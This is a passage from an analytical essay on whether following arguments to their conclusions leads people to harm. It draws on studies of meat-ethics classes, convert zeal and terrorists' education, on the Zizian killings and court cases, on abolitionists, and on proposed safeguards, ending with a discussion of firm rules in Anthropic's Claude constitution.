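| 2019, discussed meat without the film | 50% | 47% |
| 2019, comparison students | 52% | 53% |

Meat purchases fell again, by about as much under teaching assistants who ate meat as under vegetarians. The film had no detectable effect on opinions. Among students who didn't see it, agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 56%. But meat's share of their larger purchases barely changed, and the fall in its share of all their purchases, from 30% to 25%, was barely statistically significant. Schwitzgebel and colleagues are inclined to think that reading and discussion worked without the film, but they had receipts for only 113 of the students, too few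 to be confident of this. The results are equally consistent with the argument changing what students thought and the film causing much of the change in what they ate.

It is uncertain how long such changes last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study in which Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante tracked what Occidental College students bought before and after a class session on meat, climate and health. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of the students' purchases, then drifted back over the year. But in a record of more than 100,000 meals over three years, students who had received information about meat and climate cut their meat consumption by 5.6 percentage points and showed no sign of reverting.

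Other attempts to persuade people have done worse. Maya Mathur, Jacob Peacock and colleagues (2021) ran three randomized experiments with a 20-minute documentary, reported in *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*. The film changed viewers' intentions a great deal but not their eating. Mathur later worked with Seth Ariel Green and Benny Smith to combine the most rigorous trials of ways to reduce the eating of meat and other animal products, and found an average effect that was small but above zero. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, their summary of the work, concludes that no persuasive message is yet a well-validated way to reduce it. Two reviewers have since criticized the analysis, and a post about their reviews, *Can we do useful meta-analysis*, calls the analysis useful but limited in important ways.

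Arguments can therefore change conduct, as Goetz's position requires, but usually only modestly. The students still bought meat often, including those who had just called it unethical. The experiments also could not show that following the argument does harm, because the researchers chose a conclusion that most philosophers who write on the subject regard as good. It would be unethical to run the same experiment with a doctrine of holy war.

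### Whether converts are more zealous

Goetz treated it as common knowledge that adult converts are unusually zealous, and he attributed other believers' restraint to immunity acquired in a religious childhood.

The Pew Research Center tested the first part a month or so later. *The Zeal of the Convert* (2009) used a survey of about 35,000 American adults to compare people who had changed religion with people who still belonged to their childhood faith. Converts were more committed on measures including how important they said religion was, how often they attended services and whether they prayed every day. The differences were consistent but modest. These measures also cover only ordinary devotion, and people who pray daily may be as likely as their neighbors to ignore the rule about stoning.

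The first comment under *Reason as memetic immune disorder* offered another explanation for any difference between converts and people born into a religion. Converts choose their religion, and converting late in life is a radical step that usually takes some zeal, so they were already more zealous before they encountered it.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can explain. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 1,000 are zealous by temperament, and that 10% of them convert to a new faith, compared with 2% of everyone else. Of the 28 converts, 10 will be zealous, or 36%, compared with about 9% of the people who didn't convert. This difference arises without anyone losing immunity or changing temperament.

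The same objection applies to people who stay. Lukewarm believers can remain in a childhood faith out of habit, while lukewarm converts have little reason to join and may soon leave. A survey taken at one moment therefore includes the lukewarm believers who stayed but misses the converts who left.

Selection explains less about the missionaries' stories, because a zealous temperament alone doesn't explain why converts refused female teachers or demanded that the whole village confess. Reading the text without a tradition of interpretation might. To separate the two explanations, researchers could study people who changed religion for reasons unrelated to zeal, such as marriage or a ruler's decision. If these converts also took the scripture unusually literally, that would support Goetz. Researchers could also compare converts with their own children, who grow up inside the faith but in an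 equally devout household.

### Graduates, engineers and terrorism

Goetz blamed radical Islam on Muslims who brought the habit of seeking logical consistency home from Western colleges and applied it to the Koran. As evidence, he wrote that over half of 75 Muslim terrorists had gone to a Western college and only 9% had attended madrassas (Islamic religious schools). His source was a 2005 New York Times article by Peter Bergen and Swati Pandey, *The Madrassa Myth*.

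Bergen and Pandey examined 75 terrorists and reported that a majority had been to college, though not that a majority had been to a Western one. Their figure of 53% covers college education anywhere and is for the four attacks with the best records: the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in Africa, the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the 2002 Bali bombings. They mention Western universities in connection with the September 11 pilots and planners. Goetz's other figure also seems to be a slip, since Bergen and Pandey counted nine people who had attended madrassas, which is 12% of 75.

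The difference matters because Goetz's theory is about Western ideas of reason. A man who studied engineering in Cairo is evidence about the effects of college, and perhaps of engineering, but he did not pick up Enlightenment ideas by studying in Europe. The sample is also limited to people behind major attacks on Westerners. Planning such an attack may require foreign languages, technical skill and the ability to travel without attracting attention, so organizers have reason to pick recruits who have these.

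For *Engineers of Jihad* (2007), a paper they later expanded into a book, the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog assembled a larger sample of 404 members of violent Islamist groups from the Muslim world. They found information on the education of 284, of whom 196 (69%) had some higher education. They knew what 178 people had studied, and 78 of those (44%) had studied engineering, far above engineering's share of students.

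Gambetta and Hertog considered whether groups recruited engineers for their technical skills, or whether a few early members brought in their classmates, but they thought a combination of two other causes more likely. The first is that engineering attracted ambitious students in countries whose economies then failed to provide the jobs they expected. Saudi Arabia, where engineers had good prospects, was an exception to the pattern, as this explanation predicts. The second is that a taste for order and clear answers might draw people both to engineering and to a strict religious movement. As evidence, they cited survey data in which American engineering professors were more often both religious and conservative than colleagues in other fields.

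In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander mentions research that found terrorists to be disproportionately well-off and college-educated, many of them engineers. He has heard that engineering trains people to see the world in terms of right and wrong answers. He adds his own explanation, that a sufficiently clever engineer has never been "burned by arguments above his skill level," so he has no habit of distrusting a good case for terrorism.

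Gambetta and Hertog also found that engineers were almost absent from violent left-wing groups, which counts against Alexander's suggestion. Marxism comes with at least as much argument as militant Islam, so a person with no defense against clever arguments should be as vulnerable to one as to the other. The finding also counts against Goetz's explanation, because if training in logical consistency made people carry their doctrines through to violence, it should do so for whatever doctrine they held. A taste for order explains the difference better, because it affects which doctrines appeal to a person.

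Even a high share of graduates among terrorists would not show that reasoning made them terrorists. Graduates differ from other people in family income, ambition, social networks and usefulness to a violent group, and any of these could explain the high share. The records may also overrepresent graduates, since Gambetta and Hertog could not establish the education of 120 of the 404 people they studied, and leaders with degrees tend to leave fuller biographies than foot soldiers.

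The share of terrorists who are graduates is also very different from the share of graduates who become terrorists. In a hypothetical country with 1 million graduates and 4 million other adults, 100 people join a violent group, and 69 of them are graduates. Graduates join at a rate of 69 per million and other adults at about 8 per million, which makes graduates roughly nine times as likely to join. Yet 999,931 of the million graduates never do. If higher education can remove people's protection against violent doctrine, then in this country either it rarely does so, or something else still stops nearly everyone who loses that protection.

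## People who acted on their conclusions, and the safeguards proposed

Averages are a poor guide to the rare person who acts fully on a conclusion. Anna Salamon gave examples of such people in October 2010 in *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy*, a direct reply to Goetz. They include most early Communists, many people who went to war for a religion or a nation, and Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", a mathematician who wrote a treatise on what technology does to people and killed three people with homemade bombs. They also include some of her friends, who tried never to state anything literally untrue. These friends turned down jobs that required a loyalty oath to the government and refused to click on the user agreements of video games.

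Salamon thought Kaczynski's beliefs were no crazier than most people's, but that he was unusual in acting on them. A Christian who did the same might give away everything they owned and rejoice when a child died and seemed likely to have gone to heaven. Someone who felt "99% confident" about a business might bet their life savings on it. She wrote that most people avoid this because they act from habit, feeling and imitation and make up the reasons afterward. One of Goetz's commenters had made a similar guess.

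Her diagnosis of Kaczynski is doubtful. Many people share his distrust of technology, but that alone doesn't lead them to bomb anyone. He also had to believe that killing strangers was an acceptable way to fight technology, and few people believe that. The diagnosis fits religious wars better, because whole societies have believed that killing for the faith is right.

A commenter called cousin_it objected that Salamon's examples show people putting ideals ahead of personal gain, which is different from putting reasoning ahead of instinct. Cousin_it argued that people who reason only for their own benefit are fairly safe, because they drop whatever fails to help them. Michael Vassar, whom Salamon credited with many of her points, strongly disagreed, insisting that people do die in religious wars because of abnormally explicit reasoning. A commenter who sided with Vassar described how this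 might happen. A group applies a principle that is valid in one setting to another, and its members overrule a twinge of conscience because the conclusion follows from a principle they accept. The commenter's example was the Catholic Church, which values human life and openness to having children, and opposed condoms during the AIDS epidemic. But the commenter ended up agreeing even more with cousin_it, since the demand that morality be perfectly consistent is itself an ideal.

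Another commenter's experience counts against the idea that self-interest is safe. This person had joined a multi-level marketing company, where members earn money by recruiting other members, and lost a year and most of their friends. The reasoning had seemed very logical, and friends and family could offer only rules of thumb against it. But the commenter did get out. People who join a scheme to make money eventually find out whether it pays, whereas people who act for the sake of heaven or the distant future may never get a result that could change their minds.

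### The Zizians

The debate revived in 2025 because of a small group that outsiders call the Zizians, after Jack LaSota, known as Ziz. LaSota rejects the name, according to Newsday. The group grew out of the rationalist community, which formed around Yudkowsky's essays and LessWrong. WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* describes the members as young, highly intelligent computer scientists who seem to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and artificial intelligence. Authorities link the group to six deaths, including those of two of its own members.

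| Event | Who died | Who faces charges |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a landlord, Curtis Lind, in California, 2022 | Emma Borhanian, a member | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham |
| Shooting in a Pennsylvania home, December 31, 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko | Michelle Zajko, their daughter |
| Killing in California, January 2025 | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder |
| Shootout at a traffic stop in Vermont, January 20, 2025 | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member | Teresa Youngblut, for Maland's death |

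Much apart from the deaths themselves is in dispute. WHYY reported that in early 2026 seven members were in jail in three states awaiting trial. The California court had repeatedly postponed the trial of Dao and Leatham and suspended Dao's case for hearings on whether Dao was mentally fit to stand trial. Dao's lawyer said Dao was not guilty.

In June 2026, Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with first-degree murder in the deaths of her parents. Keays (2026) reported in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* that the prosecutor is certain Zajko was in the house and arranged the deaths, but does not claim to know who fired. Zajko had denied killing her parents and suggested in a court filing that her father might have killed her mother and then himself.

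Youngblut has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty. Her lawyers question the accuracy of the officers' accounts of the shooting (Keays, 2026, *'Substantial concerns'*). On September 28, 2026, the judge held the first hearing in more than a year, said she would supervise the sharing of evidence, and set another hearing for November 23 (Keays, 2026, *'If you can't do it, I'll do it'*).

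The reported charges against LaSota concern guns, drugs, trespassing and obstruction of the Pennsylvania investigation. None is for a killing. CP24 (2026) reported that her lawyer questioned in March 2026 whether she was mentally competent to stand trial. By November she was set to represent herself in the federal gun case, according to *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026).

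The best-known account of the group's motives is Ozy Brennan's August 2025 essay, *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, traces the violence to an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to choose well. Under this version, members should always escalate when threatened. They had argued for it seriously and coherently for years before anyone used a weapon. Brennan adds that isolation probably made the theory seem more plausible. Members also believed that half of the brain can sleep while the other half stays awake, and Brennan thinks their meditation techniques made it harder for them to think clearly.

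The usual argument for never giving in to threats is that people who expect you to fight won't threaten you. Suppose that giving in does 10 units of harm to you and fighting does 1,000. Someone who meets ten threats a year and always gives in suffers 100 units a year. Someone who always fights does better only if this reputation deters more than 99% of the threats, leaving fewer than one every ten years. The policy can't deter a police officer who has never heard of it. A person who took the theory seriously enough to check when it works would therefore not apply it to the police.

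This differs from the disorder Goetz described, in which reasoning exposes an old belief that people in a culture had learned to ignore. The rule about escalation had no established culture around it, so nobody had learned when to disregard it. Goetz's villagers, who encountered the Bible without a Christian upbringing, are a closer parallel than his Americans who lose their blind spots.

### Beliefs, isolation and illness

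Brennan interviewed ten people connected with several troubled rationalist groups. Most stressed that their group's beliefs were the main cause of its problems, though they thought isolation had made things worse. Many academics who study abusive groups instead treat beliefs as excuses and attribute the real control to threats, lack of sleep, isolation and a manipulative leader. Brennan also points to Snyder, who seems to have had little contact with LaSota before his arrest beyond reading her blog. If so, she had little opportunity to coerce him.

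Brennan is more confident than this evidence justifies. Brennan admits that any account of the Zizians is speculative, because the group has no former members to ask, but then calls the evidence for the decision-theory explanation unequivocal. Several of the acts that this explanation is meant to cover have been charged but not proven. People in a community that prizes argument may also be quick to assume that its members acted because of arguments. Mental illness is another possible cause, though the doubts about Dao and LaSota concern their fitness for trial, not what motivated anyone in 2022.

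Leverage Research, an independent research organization that Brennan also studied, allows a rough comparison between teams. Some teams spent up to ten hours at a time examining each other's minds using the organization's own theory of psychology. They began to talk about "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass between people, and over time many came to believe that the occult was real and powerful. Teams with practical goals, such as one that developed a cryptocurrency, tended to stay more normal. The teams shared an employer and a culture, so the difference probably had much to do with how they spent their days, though the teams may also have attracted different kinds of people.

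Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he arrived at Benton House, an early rationalist group house. He believed that the future of the observable universe depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. The belief was grandiose, but he did learn to program, and he now works as a programmer and gives to charity. Brennan credits the people around Blume with helping him use the belief to build a stable life.

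Isolation can also determine which arguments a person hears. Brent Dill led Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival. When a follower objected to his behavior, he would ask a few others what they thought. If three said he was wrong and one said he was right, he sent that person to talk to the objector. The objector could reason carefully about what they heard and still be misled, because Dill had picked the speaker for agreeing with him.

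Some members hardly reasoned for themselves. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both Leverage and the Zizians, told Brennan that they handed their thinking over to others, "but not to the typical authorities." Someone who stops trusting experts and then defers to a blogger has lost one defense without gaining much skill in reasoning. Goetz's title attributes the problem to reason, which doesn't fit such followers.

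### Reformers who followed an argument

In 1785 Thomas Clarkson won a Latin essay prize at Cambridge on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. He had entered to win the prize, but while riding to London afterward, he got off his horse, sat down by the road and concluded that if his essay was true, it was time for someone to end the slave trade. He spent years interviewing sailors and collecting evidence, including shackles and thumbscrews to show audiences. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807. By Luise's definition, Clarkson had taken the idea in his own essay seriously.

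In 1848, the women's rights convention at Seneca Falls, New York, adopted a declaration that followed the wording of the Declaration of Independence but stated that all men *and women* are created equal. The delegates took a belief that Americans already professed and removed one of the blind spots that Goetz later described. The resolution demanding the vote for women was the only one they did not pass unanimously.

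Clarkson and the delegates relied on persuasion, so their neighbors had many chances to answer them. The American abolitionist John Brown used violence. In 1856 he and his followers killed five proslavery settlers in Kansas, and in 1859 he led an armed raid on a federal arsenal, hoping to start a slave revolt. Brown was right about slavery and acted on that belief without reserve, but people still disagree about whether he was right to kill.

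These cases can't show how often acting on unusual conclusions does harm. Suppose ten people become notorious for such harm. The rate is 1% if 1,000 people acted on unusual conclusions, but 0.01% if 100,000 did. Nobody knows which is closer, because nobody counts the people who act on such conclusions harmlessly, for example by refusing to click on user agreements. The rate would also mean little without a comparable rate for people who follow convention, some of whom also commit murder. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, but that their dysfunction is more interesting, because a murder with a philosophical justification attracts more attention. The well-known successes are a biased sample too, since people remember Clarkson better than the many campaigners whose causes failed or deserved to fail.

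### What the safeguards would stop, and what they would cost

Salamon wanted people to learn where their reasoning fails rather than avoid using it. She compared reasoning to a friend who is often wrong. Once you know his limits, you can listen to him without being misled. She recommended five skills.

1. Recognize implicit knowledge. Notice when habits or customs have a better track record than conclusions you have worked out from scratch.
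2. Plan for errors. Check a conclusion against several theories, data sets and experts, and build safeguards into any plan that depends on it.
3. Beware of rapid changes of belief. If your opinions follow whatever you last read, you are giving too much weight to the arguments in front of you.
4. Keep your concrete expectations in view alongside your abstract beliefs. Salamon imagines an advocate of Communism who has a sinking feeling while giving a tour of Stalin's Russia.
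5. Let your actual wants and feelings set some of your priorities. People who adopt a grand goal that isn't really theirs, such as abolishing suffering, may find that they have no motivation or that they are doing things they dread.

The second skill offers the most protection against violence, because nobody can undo a killing after finding a mistake in the argument for it. The third would have helped Alexander with Velikovsky. The fifth might not have helped with Kaczynski at all, if anger drove him. An abolitionist would have lost little by practicing most of these skills, and Clarkson's years of collecting evidence are a good example of the second. The first is riskier, because slavery had a long track record and looked successful to the people who profited from it and kept the accounts.

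The commenter who had joined the marketing company thought Salamon was too dismissive of the danger. The commenter wrote that being able to list your biases doesn't make you immune to them, and that everyone thinks it will never happen to them. Salamon noted an objection that studies show people cannot discount a source they know to be unreliable, but she thought keeping track of when the source had been right should help at least somewhat.

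Another commenter proposed giving up on abstract reasoning and copying the beliefs and actions of people whose lives seem to be going fairly well. This would have stopped Kaczynski but not the wars on Salamon's list, which people joined alongside their neighbors. It would also have led an abolitionist in a slaveholding town to abandon the cause. Someone replied that the approach fails if everyone adopts it, which is true of Alexander's advice too.

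Goetz's test, to be suspicious of conclusions that feel repulsive, would probably have stopped most people from attacking a landlord. It would not have saved the commenter from the marketing company, because nothing about the company felt repulsive. The test also depends on a feeling that, according to Vassar's supporter, determined reasoners notice and overrule. For an abolitionist, the result depends on what they apply the test to. Many white people found racial equality repulsive, but the shackles and thumbscrews were also repulsive, which is why Clarkson used them in his campaign.

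Brennan suggests that rationalists talk more about "ethical injunctions", meaning rules against acts such as murder that a person should follow even when there is a really good argument for breaking them. Brennan is also suspicious of long, abstract arguments, especially those that conclude that hurting people is acceptable. A person can keep to a firm rule without finding the flaw in an argument for breaking it. A rule against murder would have prevented Kaczynski's bombings and the killing of the Zajkos and Lind if the people responsible had kept to it, but it would have done nothing about the misery at Leverage.

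How much good a line prevents depends on where a person draws it. A rule against murder would not have hindered Clarkson or the women at Seneca Falls, though it would have stopped John Brown in Kansas. A rule against theft or lawbreaking would have prevented far more good, because American law treated enslaved people as property and punished those who helped them escape. Even a rule against all killing would have burdened enslaved people most, since some of them could get free only by force.

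The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 sets a few firm prohibitions, which Claude should keep even when it meets a seemingly compelling argument for breaking one, including an argument it has produced itself. Claude may grant that the argument is interesting and still decline. Anthropic accepts that a prohibition might occasionally be wrong, but reasons that reliable behavior in these few high-stakes cases is worth some loss of ethical nuance. On other questions, Claude may reach unconventional ethical conclusions but should keep a strong default toward conventional behavior. If a conclusion seriously conflicts with values that most people share, such as opposition to murder and exploitation, Claude should take this as a strong sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, however valid it seems. Anthropic offers this as a check on conclusions that turn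 out to be brittle or harmful, and thinks it matters more for a new and potentially powerful kind of entity. The two parts of this advice would have conflicted in 1785, when the slave trade was conventional and opposing exploitation meant siding with Clarkson against it.
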